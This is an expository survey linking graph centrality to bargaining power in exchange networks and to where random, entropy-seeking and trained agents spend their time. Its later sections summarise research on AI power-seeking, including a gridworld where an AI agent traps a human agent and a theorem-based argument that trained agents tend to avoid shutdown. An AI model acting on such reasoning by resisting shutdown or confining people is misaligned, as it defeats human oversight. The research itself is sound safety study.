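The standard centrality measures rank the middle person first, or tied for first in the case of degree. Emerson's 1972 power-dependence theory predicts otherwise. It holds that I have power over you to the extent that you depend on me, and you depend on me if I have something you want and can't easily get elsewhere. From this, Cook and colleagues concluded that the people next to the ends would be the strongest, and the middle person no stronger than the people at the ends.

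They tested this in the laboratory on the line of five, and in computer simulations on the line and three larger networks. In the larger ones, the middle person has three neighbours, and each neighbour is also the only 24-point partner of one, two or three end people. Bonacich lists how much the neighbours earned per deal:

| Network | Neighbour's points from the middle person | Neighbour's points from an end person |
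|---|---|---|
| 5 people, laboratory | 13.97 | 15.43 |
| 5 people, simulation | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 7 people, simulation | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 people, simulation | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 people, simulation | 19.34 | 20.00 |

An equal split would be 12 points each, so the neighbours got more than an equal share everywhere. In the laboratory their advantage over the middle person was modest, about 14 points to 10. But the averages leave out rounds in which somebody made no deal, and these rounds mostly hurt the middle and end people.

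Numbering the people from 1 to 5 shows why. Every 24-point deal includes either person 2 or person 4, so at most two such deals can happen in a round. Persons 1, 3 and 5 therefore compete for two partners, and one of them has to go without. Whoever missed out has a reason to ask for less in the next round. Persons 2 and 4 don't face this pressure, because each can turn to an end person who has no better partner. Person 3 also has two possible partners, but both can deal with an end person instead.

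One result also contradicts power-dependence theory. Cook and colleagues expected the middle and end people to be equally weak, but the middle person gave up fewer points than the end people in all five comparisons. This is more puzzling because only the end people had the 8-point link as an alternative. That link may also explain why the neighbours' earnings stopped rising at about 20. An end person who can get 4 points by splitting an 8-point deal equally has little reason to accept less than 4 out of 24.

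### A centrality measure with a negative weight

Bonacich wanted a single measure that would cover both the communication experiments and this result. In eigenvector centrality, important neighbours always raise a node's score. He added a parameter β that sets how much they matter and in which direction:

c(x) = Σ A(x, y) · (α + β · c(y)), summed over all y.

As before, A(x, y) is 1 if a link joins x and y and 0 otherwise. The constant α only sets the scale, and Bonacich chooses it so that the squares of the scores add up to the number of people. Substituting the formula into itself gives

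c(x) = α · (W₁ + βW₂ + β²W₃ + …),

where Wₖ is the number of walks of length k that start at x. The sum converges if β is smaller in size than 1 divided by the largest λ in the eigenvector equation.

If β is 0, only direct links count and the score is proportional to degree. As β rises towards its upper limit, the scores approach eigenvector centrality. Bonacich illustrates a positive β with a message that each recipient passes on to each contact with probability β. With α set to 1, c(x) is then the expected number of transmissions that x sets off. If β is negative, walks of odd length raise the score and walks of even length lower it. People then score higher if they have many partners, but lower if those partners have many other partners.

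The sign of β corresponds to a distinction from Emerson's theory. Links are *negatively connected* if an exchange over one rules out an exchange over another, as when each person may make only one deal per round. Bonacich calls links *positively connected* if an exchange over one depends on an exchange over another. Messages are an example, because nobody can pass on a message before receiving it. (Neuhofer and colleagues use "positive" more broadly, for networks in which exchanges do not affect each other.)

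On the line, symmetry leaves only three unknown scores, which we can call e for an end, n for its neighbour and m for the middle:

e = α + βn
n = 2α + β(e + m)
m = 2α + 2βn

Solving these gives the ratio

e : n : m = (1 + 2β) : (2 + 3β) : (2 + 4β).

The neighbours score higher than the middle when β is negative and lower when it is positive. At β = −0.5, the first and last terms are both 0, so only the two neighbours have a nonzero score. The squares of their scores must add up to 5, so each scores √2.5, or about 1.58.

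| β | Ends | Neighbours | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.49 | 1.34 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 1.28 |

With β between −0.5 and 0, the measure also ranks the middle above the ends, which matches the puzzling detail in the results. But Bonacich chose the sign of β after seeing the results, so matching the order of three positions is weak evidence for the formula. The argument for a negative β is stronger, because it follows from the rule of one deal per round.

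The formula ranks the middle person in the seven-person network first for every β, although that person lost in the simulation. The middle person has three links, the neighbours have two and the ends have one. The numbers of two-step walks are 6, 4 and 2, twice the numbers of links, and every further step doubles them again. The scores are therefore always in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1.

Bonacich's solution was to let the end people contribute to their neighbours' scores but receive nothing from them. The ends then score 0, and their neighbours score higher than the middle person once β falls below −1/3. He admits this is ad hoc. It also requires knowing in advance which people are too weak to count, which is part of what the measure is meant to show.

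### Why odd and even distances matter

Markovsky, Willer and Patton proposed a different index in 1988 that doesn't need this repair. According to Centrality Zoo's *Graph theoretic power index (GPI)*, it counts only paths that do not intersect, and subtracts the number of even-length paths from the number of odd-length ones. The person in the middle of the seven-person network has three paths of length 1 and three of length 2, so their index is 0. Each neighbour of the middle person has two paths of length 1, one of length 2 and one of length 3, so their index is 2. Each person at an end has an index of 0. On the line of five, the index is 0, 2, 0, 2, 0.

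The reason for this alternation is clearest in a game-theoretic version of the problem. Call a division of the points *stable* if no two linked people could both do better by leaving their current deals and making one with each other. Any two linked people must then have at least 24 points between them. If we ignore the 8-point link, the people in the line can earn at most 48 points in total per round. Persons 1 and 2 need at least 24, and so do persons 3 and 4, which leaves nothing for person 5. By the same argument, pairing 2 with 3 and 4 with 5 leaves nothing for person 1, and pairing 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 leaves nothing for person 3. Persons 2 and 4 therefore each get all 24 points from their deals. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call players in the position of 1, 3 and 5 *under-demanded* and their partners *over-demanded*.

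By the same argument, the middle person on a line of three gets everything. On a line of seven, the strong people are 2, 4 and 6, so the middle person is strong again. Bonacich's measure gives the same result for the line of seven at β = −0.5, where these three people have equal scores and the other four have 0. Closeness and betweenness rank the middle person first on lines of three, five and seven, which matches that person's strength on lines of three and seven but not five.

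On a line of four, everybody can make a deal at once and no one has to be left out. Cook and Yamagishi suggested in 1992 that partners will then split the points so that both gain equally compared with their best alternative. Suppose a person next to an end gets x points from that end person. Their best alternative is to offer the other inner person x points and keep 24 − x, while the end person has no alternative at all. Equal gains mean

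x − (24 − x) = 24 − x,

so x is 16. Adding a fifth person to the line would raise this to 24 for those next to the ends. Markovsky and colleagues later called these two situations *weak power* and *strong power*.

Some networks have no stable division. Three people who are all linked to one another can make only one deal, worth 24 points, but stability would require each pair to have at least 24 between them, and so the three to have at least 36. Whoever is left out can always tempt one of the other two away. The line of five has the same problem if we include the 8-point link, because the two end people, who should both get nothing, could then do better by dealing with each other.

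This suggests where strong power should occur in larger networks. *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010) lists two predictors, the presence of people with only one possible partner and the absence of triangles, neither of which is a centrality score.

### Larger networks and other rules

*A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010) tested such predictions on networks of 36 people. The two players on each link had 60 seconds to agree on how to split $2. Players could see the offers made to them, how many partners each neighbour had, and the best offers available to those neighbours. In most of the main session's 54 games, at least some players could make fewer deals than they had links.

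In three irregular networks where everyone could make only one deal, a player's share of a deal had a correlation of 0.59 with the player's number of partners and −0.60 with the average number of partners among the player's neighbours. Having more partners therefore helped a player about as much as having well-connected neighbours hurt, which is the pattern a negative β would produce.

The effect changed sign again at the next step. Chakraborty and colleagues built a network with two groups of three players. All six players had 6 partners, and each of those partners had 7. The players two steps away from the first group included people with only one partner, while those two steps away from the second group belonged to a tightly linked cluster. Players in the first group got 35% of their deals on average, and those in the second got 57%. The first group's partners could fall back on people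 with no other options, just as persons 2 and 4 could on the line.

However, the splits were much less extreme than stable divisions would imply. On the three irregular networks, the theory predicts at least 30 deals in which one side takes 98% or more. Chakraborty and colleagues found six such deals, and only ten in which one side took over 90%. Across the whole session, a third of the 1,271 deals were split exactly equally. Personality also mattered, as players who took longer to close their deals got larger shares (correlation 0.67).

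An earlier session by the same researchers used many of the same networks but did not limit the number of deals, so a player's links did not compete with one another. In that session, 82% of deals were equal splits. The advantage of a good position depended on exclusion and mostly disappeared when nobody had to be excluded. This is close to a direct test of the explanation, but not all the networks were the same, and some games in the earlier session also included costs for making deals.

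Intermediate limits had a similar effect. On a regular grid where everyone had four partners, players who could make only one deal got 57% when they bargained with players who could make three. Someone who needs to make three deals cannot turn down as many offers. The two kinds of player had equivalent positions in the graph, so any centrality score would have been the same for both.

The form of exchange matters even when the network and the limits stay the same. In the experiments so far, people negotiated binding agreements, but people can also do each other favours without knowing whether they will get anything back. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicts that people in strong positions will exploit their positions less when exchanging favours, and Neuhofer and colleagues report that the experiment confirmed this. They also describe a 1984 study in which two people in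 weak positions could join forces against someone in a stronger one. The weaker two often did, and the coalition and its opponent then split the points almost equally.

Sociologists have not settled on one formula for bargaining power in exchange networks. In a 2008 comparison of ten theories, the best was a later version of the graph-theoretic power index that also includes how strongly people resist a bad deal. The 1992 theory of equal gains came ninth.

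### From rival people to the states of one agent

The middle person's disadvantage in the exchange network doesn't imply that an agent on the line of five states should avoid the middle. The middle person loses because persons 2 and 4 have interests of their own and can turn down an offer, as person 2 might if they prefer to deal with person 1. The nodes in a state graph are situations that the same agent can be in, so they have no preferences that could block the agent's moves.

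The equations show the difference. If an agent behaves optimally, the value of a state is

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max V(s′),

where the maximum is over the states it can reach in one step. A more valuable neighbour can only raise V(s), never lower it. In Bonacich's terms, the states of a single agent are positively connected, although the agent takes the best neighbour instead of adding them all up. In the exchange network, by contrast, the middle person is weak precisely because both neighbours are strong.

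A warning about how to use centrality does carry over. Borgatti's argument that each measure assumes a particular kind of flow applies here in an extreme form. In a line of five people, the middle person has the advantage if they pass messages, but the people next to the ends have it if they make exclusive deals. The graph doesn't show which is happening, so someone who knows only the links could not tell whether β should be positive or negative, let alone how large.

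Bonacich suggests that one could instead estimate β from data on who actually has power. In a study of American railroads around 1900, he and William Roy found that the railroads most central to the whole network of shared directors were not particularly important. The powerful ones were at the centres of separate business communities. A negative β would fit that pattern, and it might become positive if the communities later merged. But such an estimate describes power that has already been observed. To predict visits in a new environment, one would have to know the process beforehand.

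### Two agents in one maze

Rivalry can return when several agents share an environment. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo [Simon Suo], 2022) extended POWER to two agents in a gridworld, where each state consists of both agents' positions. One agent, H, stands for a human, and the other, A, for a powerful AI that learns much faster.

They modelled this difference by training the agents one after the other:

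1. They drew a random reward function for each agent. The rewards were independent, so neither agent had any reason to help or harm the other for its own sake.
2. H learned the best policy for its own rewards while A moved at random.
3. They froze H's policy and let A learn the best response to it.
4. They let both policies run together and recorded how much reward each agent could expect from every joint state.

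Repeating this for many pairs of reward functions and averaging the results gives each agent's POWER in every joint state, scaled as for a single agent. H learned its policy before A learned its own, so H's policy is no longer optimal at this point. H's POWER therefore measures how well a human can do in a world that an AI has since adapted to its own goals.

The maze had 31 cells, which makes 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. H had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and A was in a dead end. In one comparison with short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), H stayed in the same cell, and its POWER was 0.680 when A was in a corridor and 0.653 when A was at a junction. A's POWER was highest at junctions and depended very little on where H was.

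Harris and simonsdsuo then computed the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all joint states. A negative correlation means that states which are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They did this with and without a rule that the agents may not occupy the same cell:

| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
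| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals were unrelated. For short-sighted agents, banning shared cells reduced the conflict, because both agents lose options when they are next to each other and so both benefit from being apart. For far-sighted agents, the ban made the conflict worse, because A could now trap H in a dead-end corridor. A had the most POWER in exactly the states where H was inside the corridor and A was close enough to block the exit. This advantage appeared rather suddenly at discount rates somewhere above 0.9.

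On the line of five states, blocking can make centrality relevant again. Suppose a blocker stays in one state and a second, long-sighted agent, which cannot pass it, starts at random in one of the other four. The second agent's rewards are uniform random and depend only on its own position. Its POWER would approach 5/6, or 0.83, if the whole line were available. This falls to 0.80 with the blocker at an end, 0.69 with it in state 2, and 0.67 with it in the middle. The loss increases with the betweenness of the blocker's state, which on a line is the number of pairs of states that the blocker separates.

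But a blocker that knows where the other agent is should not always choose the middle. If the other agent is in state 1, a blocker in state 2 confines it to a single state and cuts its POWER to 1/2, compared with 2/3 for a blocker in the middle. The trap in the maze was similar, because A gained most from guarding one corridor when H was inside it. A centrality score computed from the maze alone cannot account for where H is.

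Whether another agent's central position is good or bad also depends on that agent's goals. In a smaller, three-by-three grid, where the agents could share a cell, H had less POWER when A was in the centre if their rewards were independent. If their rewards were identical, H had more POWER when A was in the centre, and preferred A to be there rather than itself. The correlation between H's POWER and A's was about −0.5 with independent rewards and exactly 1 with identical ones. When the experimenters mixed the two cases, this correlation reached zero at a reward correlation of about 0.2, though that threshold depends on how one mixes them. Shared goals therefore have an effect like changing β from negative to positive.

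These results also depend on how the experiments assign rewards. Each agent receives a separate random reward for every *pair* of positions, so A's reward depends on where H is even though their goals are unrelated. A can therefore gain by holding H in place, because it can then choose more freely which pair of positions comes about. If A's rewards depended only on its own position, trapping H would gain it nothing unless H was in its way. The experiments measured POWER and did not count visits, so they don't show how often A would go to the corridor and block it.

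## Agents that move at random or maximize entropy: degree and eigenvector centrality

Unlike most of the agents so far, an agent at the start of training has no goal, so its visits depend only on which moves are possible and how it chooses among them. Centrality gives the exact proportions of visits for two such agents. An agent that chooses evenly among its moves visits states in proportion to their degree, counting the option to stay. An agent that keeps its whole path as unpredictable as possible visits them in proportion to the square of their eigenvector centrality. But both results depend on how many actions correspond to each arrow in the state graph, which the graph does not show.

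### Even choices and degree

Suppose that every move can be reversed in one step, and that an agent in state x takes each of its k(x) available moves with probability 1/k(x). Its long-run share of time in x is then

k(x) / K,

where K is the total number of moves in all states. To see why, suppose the shares already have these values. The agent then makes any particular move from x to y in a fraction k(x)/K × 1/k(x) = 1/K of all steps. This is the same for every arrow, so the agent goes from x to y as often as from y to x, and the shares don't change. If the graph is connected and the agent can stay in at least one state, the shares approach these values from any start.

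On the line of five states, each end has two moves and each other state has three, for a total of 13. Each end therefore gets 15.4% of the visits, and each of the other three states gets 23.1%. If the agent could not stay in place, these shares would be 12.5% and 25%, exactly proportional to degree. The middle state gets no more visits than its neighbours, although it has the highest closeness and betweenness.

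One-way moves break the rule. If there is no arrow from state 5 to state 4, the agent eventually enters state 5 and never leaves, although that state has only one move. (Links on Wikipedia are also one-way, and the unbiased random walker's visits there followed PageRank more closely than degree.)

Untrained agents do not necessarily choose actions evenly, either. In *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, Adamczyk (2025) studied agents that use a neural network with random weights to turn their position directly into an action. Such a network gives similar actions in nearby positions, so the agents moved in nearly straight lines at first. When Adamczyk drew a new random network at every step, the agents wandered as in a random walk. In a test where agents had to pass through a narrow opening in a barrier, those with a fixed network often missed it, while those with changing networks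 got through, but slowly. Agents that started with a fixed network and later switched to changing ones explored more effectively.

On the line too, the degree rule holds only if the agent makes a fresh random choice at every step. An agent that instead picks one random move for each state and repeats it on every visit soon stays in one state or shuttles between two. Averaged over all such policies and starting states, it spends 19.2% of its time in each end state, 20.8% in each state next to an end, and 20.0% in the middle state, so degree has almost no effect.

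### The most varied path and eigenvector centrality

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is −Σ p log₂ p bits, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. An agent that chooses evenly therefore maximizes the entropy of its next move, but not of its whole path, because stepping to an end of the line leaves it with fewer choices afterwards.

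Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, found the walk that does. Their longer review, *The various facets of random walk entropy* (2010), traces the underlying mathematics to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and to later work by Parry. From state x, the agent moves to state y with probability

P(x → y) = e(y) / (λ · e(x)),

where e is eigenvector centrality and λ is the largest constant that solves its equation. The neighbours' scores add up to λ · e(x) by definition, so these probabilities add up to 1. (If the agent can stay, x counts as one of its own neighbours, which raises λ by 1.)

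Multiplying these probabilities along a path cancels every score except the first and last, so a path of t steps from x to z has probability e(z) / (λᵗ · e(x)), whichever states it passes through. All paths of the same length between the same two states are therefore equally likely. The number of possible paths grows by a factor of λ per step, so no way of moving can have a long-run entropy above log₂ λ bits per step, and this walk reaches that limit.

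The agent visits states in proportion to e(x)². With these shares, it moves from x to y at a rate proportional to

e(x)² × e(y) / (λ · e(x)) = e(x) · e(y) / λ,

which is the same in both directions, so the shares again stay constant.

The eigenvector scores on the line are 0.50, 0.87 and 1 from end to middle. Their squares are 0.25, 0.75 and 1, so the agent spends 8.3% of its time in each end state, 25% in each state next to an end and 33.3% in the middle. From state 2, it has a 42% chance of moving to the middle, a 37% chance of staying and a 21% chance of moving to the end. Its path has an entropy of 1.45 bits per step, compared with 1.40 for an agent that chooses evenly among its moves, and it spends little more than half as much time at the ends as that agent does.

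The two agents behave identically if every state has the same number of moves, because eigenvector centrality is then the same everywhere. But removing a few links can make them behave very differently. Burda and colleagues removed random links from a 40 × 40 grid whose opposite edges were joined. An agent that chooses evenly among its moves visits a node missing one link three quarters as often as an intact one, wherever the node is. With enough links missing, the maximal-entropy agent spent nearly all its time in one roughly circular area with no missing links. Their review also describes a ladder 512 rungs long with about a tenth of the rungs missing, where this agent concentrated in an intact stretch of about 50 rungs. Predicting visits from eigenvector centrality therefore requires an accurate map, because small changes far from a state can affect how often the agent visits it.

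Neither agent visits bottlenecks especially often. A random walker spends 7% of its time at the bridge between two groups of four nodes, and the maximal-entropy agent spends 5.9%.

### Foresight connects the two measures

Researchers in reinforcement learning often add a bonus for entropy to an agent's reward, so that it keeps trying different actions. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, removed the external reward and kept only the entropy. If every move is certain and has its own result, the value of a state for their agent is

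V(x) = ln Σ exp(γV(y)), summed over all moves from x to y,

and the agent chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(γV(y)).

At γ = 0, all moves are equally likely, so the agent is an ordinary random walker. As γ approaches 1, exp(γV) becomes proportional to eigenvector centrality, and the agent follows the maximal-entropy walk. On the line, its long-run shares change gradually between these extremes:

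| γ | Ends (1 and 5) | States 2 and 4 | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.3% | 24.3% | 26.9% |
| 0.9 | 9.2% | 24.9% | 31.8% |
| Near 1 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% |

The right centrality measure depends on how far ahead the agent looks, because a short-sighted agent counts only the moves it has now, while a long-sighted one also counts the moves it will have later.

Long-sighted agents also avoid dead ends. If there is no arrow from state 5 to state 4, an agent in state 5 has only one possible future, so that future has no entropy. At γ = 0.9, an agent in state 4 enters state 5 only about once in 11,000 steps. In the limit as γ approaches 1, it never does, and it divides its time among the other four states in shares of 13.8%, 36.2%, 36.2% and 13.8%. But the agent that chooses evenly ends up in state 5 for good. On a graph with one-way moves, the square of eigenvector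 centrality becomes the product of its incoming and outgoing versions. State 5's outgoing score is 0, so its product is also 0.

Not every "entropy-regularized" agent behaves this way. Many algorithms penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy, and *EVAL* (2025) notes that most work uses the uniform policy as the reference. Without any other reward, such an agent does best by following the reference policy exactly, so with a uniform reference it is an ordinary random walker at every γ. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explain that this objective subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions at each step, which cancels the advantage of states with many actions. Two agents with entropy bonuses may therefore follow different centrality measures.

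### Several actions behind one arrow

On the line, the ends have two moves and the other states have three. A programmer might instead give every state the same three actions (left, right and stay), so that an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. The state graph is unchanged, since each end still has one arrow to its neighbour and one to itself, but two actions now correspond to the arrow from an end to itself.

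Every state then has three actions, and both agents choose evenly among them. They spend 20% of their visits on each of the five states. Neither degree nor eigenvector centrality computed from the drawn graph predicts this.

Both formulas give the correct 20% if A(x, y) is the number of actions that lead from x to y, rather than 1 whenever there is a link. *Maximal entropy random walks and central Markov chains* (2025) covers the general case of weighted links, in which a path's probability is proportional to its weight.

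The effect can be much larger if the agent has more actions in one direction than in the other. Suppose each state on the line has one action that moves left, one that stays and two that move right, and that an agent moving into a wall stays in place. Both agents then move right twice as often as left, and each state gets twice as many visits as the state to its left. The shares from state 1 to state 5 are 3.2%, 6.5%, 12.9%, 25.8% and 51.6%. The most visited state is at an edge, although the drawn graph is still symmetric.

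Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar case in a four-room grid. The agent started in the bottom right corner and received a reward for reaching the top left corner within 100 steps. As the experimenters added copies of the action "right", soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, failed more often to reach the goal, and its agent wandered near the starting corner.

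Baram and colleagues also trained an agent to maximize the entropy of the next *state* instead of the next action, in addition to the reward, so that actions with the same result count as one. It reached the goal despite the copies, but to do so it had to choose very unevenly among its actions. On the line with walls, a long-sighted agent that maximized only the entropy of next states would return to shares of 8.3%, 25% and 33.3%. Predictions from the drawn graph are therefore better suited to agents that count results than to agents that count actions.

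Extra actions can also add arrows that lead backwards. *On the Complexity of Exploration in Goal-Driven Navigation* (Al-Shedivat, Lee and colleagues, 2018) calculated how long a random walk takes on average to escape each of seven layouts of locked rooms. The walk moved between subgoals, such as picking up a key or opening a door. The averages ranged from 8.4 to 29.2 steps. When the agent could also drop keys, they rose to between 16.5 and 86.1 steps in the same layouts.

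### Varied paths and even coverage

An agent can also aim to vary which states it visits, rather than which path it takes. This goal is common in research on exploration, where the agent should see as much of its environment as possible before it receives a task. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) maximizes the entropy of the combinations of state and action that an agent uses in the long run. This entropy would be highest if the agent used every combination equally often.

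On the line of five states, this again makes the time spent in each state proportional to its degree. There are 13 combinations of state and move, and an agent that chooses evenly among its moves already uses each combination in 1/13 of its steps. An agent that maximized only the entropy of the states it visited would instead spend 20% of its time in each state, for example by moving to each neighbour with probability 1/3 and otherwise staying.

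| What the agent varies as much as possible | Ends | States 2 and 4 | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its next move | 15.4% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Its whole path (γ near 1) | 8.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Its combinations of state and move | 15.4% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| The states it visits | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Adamczyk and colleagues tested their method, EVE, on a grid with a cliff. Stepping off the cliff sends the agent back to the start. The agent can't undo this move in one step, so choosing actions equally often no longer gives even coverage. EVE's agent used the combinations of state and action almost equally often. To do this, it had to choose its actions very unevenly, because it first had to get away from the cliff. EVE achieved better coverage than earlier algorithms and needed fewer updates. However, it was given all the possible moves in advance, and each move always had the same result.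 The experiment therefore tests whether EVE can find the right policy for a known graph, not how evenly an agent explores an unknown one.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested how an agent that maximizes path entropy behaves when it can die. Their arena had four rooms, each with a food source in a corner. The agent could move in eight directions or stay, lost one unit of energy per step, and could no longer move once its energy ran out. They compared it with a random walker and with an agent that maximized food. The food agent also took some random actions, just often enough that it survived about as long as the entropy agent.

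The entropy agent visited all four rooms, and it reached every location unless food restored very little energy. The food agent spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker starved before exploring much of the arena. When the entropy agent was low on energy, it took almost the same route to the food every time.

A map of the rooms could not predict this change in behaviour, because the agent's state also includes its energy. Running out of energy is a dead end, like state 5 without its arrow back, and the agent avoids it for the same reason, though it gets no reward for eating or surviving. In the same arena, an agent that maximized five-step empowerment alternated between the middle of a room and the food. It also valued having many options, but unlike the entropy agent, it had no reason to use them.

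### Adding reward

An agent with both a reward and an entropy bonus has to weigh one against the other. A *temperature*, written τ, sets the weight of entropy. If every move is certain and the agent is long-sighted, it follows each path with a probability proportional to

exp(total reward on the path / τ),

apart from a factor for the path's two ends. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) describes the same principle: optimal policies make paths with more reward more likely. With no reward, all the paths are equally likely again and the agent follows the maximal-entropy walk.

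Suppose only state 5 on the line has a reward. Each step there then multiplies a path's weight by a fixed factor, which is larger if the reward is higher or the temperature lower. The long-run shares are:

| Factor per step in state 5 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reward) | 8.3% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| 1.5 | 3.5% | 12.6% | 24.2% | 34.0% | 25.7% |
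| 2 | 0.8% | 4.0% | 12.8% | 35.4% | 47.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 9.2% | 90.7% |

An optimal agent without an entropy bonus would spend all its time in state 5. At a factor of 1.5, the most visited state is state 4, which lies between the most central state and the rewarded one.

One can calculate these shares as before. *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021) derives the optimal policy from an eigenvector of a matrix that combines the possible moves with their rewards. In effect, the reward changes the weights of the arrows, and a modified eigenvector centrality still predicts the visits exactly. But computing this centrality requires knowing the reward. The calculation also assumes that a given move from a state always has the same outcome, and Adamczyk and colleagues note that random outcomes require an additional step.

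If we don't know which state has the reward, we can average over all five possibilities. The shares of time from end to middle are then 8.3%, 25% and 33.3% without reward, 13.4%, 24.0% and 25.2% at a factor of 2, and 20% each when the reward dominates. The stronger the agent's unknown goal compared with its preference for variety, the less we can predict from the graph where it will spend its time.

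## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

An optimal agent on the line of five states knows every reward and goes straight to the best state. A trained agent has to discover the rewards by trial and error, usually with a neural network that will later encounter situations that weren't in its training. It may miss good states, or learn to go somewhere that only coincided with reward during training. The theorems about optimal policies therefore don't automatically apply to it.

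### Retargetable training

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It considers any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and produces an agent with some probability of ending up in each of two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if, whenever θ makes A more likely than B, θ can be rearranged to make B more likely than A.

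Their simplest example is a Pac-Man who can either die at once or survive and get a cherry or an apple. Suppose he values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, so he chooses to die. If we swap the values of death and the cherry, he chooses the cherry, and if we swap those of death and the apple, he chooses the apple. Each assignment of values that leads to death therefore has two rearrangements that lead to survival. Of the six possible assignments of these three values, two lead to death and four to survival.

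In general, a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if n rearrangements have this effect on every setting that favours A. The rearranged settings must also be allowed as inputs and must all be different, so that none counts twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, within every orbit (all the rearrangements of one setting),

number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A.

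The proof does not assume that the agent is optimal, so the theorem also covers a Pac-Man who picks one of the three outcomes at random, and one who takes a number from 1 to 6 as his setting and dies only if it is 1. It does not cover a Pac-Man who always walks into the ghost, because no setting can change what he does. A trained agent meets the condition if changing the reward function changes its behaviour in the right way, even if the agent does not pursue its reward.

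Whether a real training procedure meets this condition is a separate question. Turner and Tadepalli discuss it using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Their claims about the game have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| An agent that picks its first action by that action's reward prefers the other four actions to "down" for at least four times as many reward functions | Proof |
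| The same holds for a simple learner that tries out first actions and estimates their rewards | Proof |
| An agent that maximizes the reward of the screen at step 1,000 tends to leave the first room | Proof, combined with an informal argument that far more screens require leaving than staying |
| An algorithm that can explore three more rooms is retargetable away from the first | Argument about a hypothetical algorithm |
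| Go-Explore, an algorithm built for exploration, is more retargetable than DQN, an older one | Informal argument from how well each explores |
| Better algorithms are generally more retargetable | Speculation |

The proofs about first actions and about final screens can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose there are five possible first actions and all but "down" kill the player. An agent that rates actions will usually choose one of the other four and die. An agent that rates final screens will usually choose "down", because a living player can reach many more final screens than a dead one. So before counting actions or outcomes, one has to know which of them the reward function distinguishes.

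The argument about the three extra rooms uses a reward function that gives each type of item a fixed positive value. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. If it leaves, it can finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. Turner and Tadepalli reason that an agent which stays must value keys above swords, so swapping the two values sends it out for the sword. (An agent that could fetch both would leave in any case, since both are worth more than the key alone. The swap matters only if the agent has learned to fetch one item but not both.)

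DQN never learned to leave the first room, so rearranging the item values could not make it leave, even though its state graph is the same as Go-Explore's. Where a trained agent goes depends on the part of the graph that it explored during training.

Limited exploration can turn a central state into a peripheral one. Suppose an agent starts at state 1 on the line of five states and never gets beyond state 3 during training. If rewards are independent and random, and the agent learns to go to the best state it has seen, it will end up at each of states 1, 2 and 3 a third of the time. State 3 has the highest betweenness on the full line, but this agent never passes through it on the way to another state.

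### Goals that fit the training

Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged rewards applies here too, because designers do not choose rewards at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take the effect of training into account. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, that fits its behaviour in training but may differ from the reward its designers used.

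Their argument has five steps:

1. Record what the trained agent does in every state it visited during training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains all reward functions for which these actions are optimal.
2. Put the agent in a new state, where one action certainly shuts it down and the others lead to more new states.
3. Take any goal in the set that makes shutdown the best choice. Pick a *recurrent* state, one that the agent can reach from here and then revisit forever, and swap its reward with that of the shutdown state.
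4. Neither state occurred in training, so the swapped goal still fits the agent's training behaviour and belongs to the set.
5. The swapped goal makes avoiding shutdown better, provided the agent is sufficiently long-sighted.

The last step depends on how often the agent can collect each reward. It can collect the shutdown reward only once. Suppose it can reach the recurrent state in three steps and then stay there. At γ = 0.9, its discounted visits to that state add up to 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1, counting from the step after the choice. If the reward is 10 for shutdown, 1 per step in the recurrent state and 0 everywhere else, shutting down is worth 10 and staying on is worth 8.1, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and staying on is worth 81, so the agent stays on.

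The swap works whenever the discounted number of visits is greater than 1. If n recurrent states meet this condition, every goal that favours shutdown is paired with n different goals that favour avoiding it. If training picks a goal uniformly from the compatible set, the agent therefore avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1).

For example, suppose the agent can either shut down or enter the line of five states at state 1. At γ = 0.9, all five states meet the condition, so the bound is 5/6. At γ = 0.6, only states 1 and 2 meet it, and the bound falls to 2/3. Centrality affects the calculation only in that distant states need a higher γ to meet the condition.

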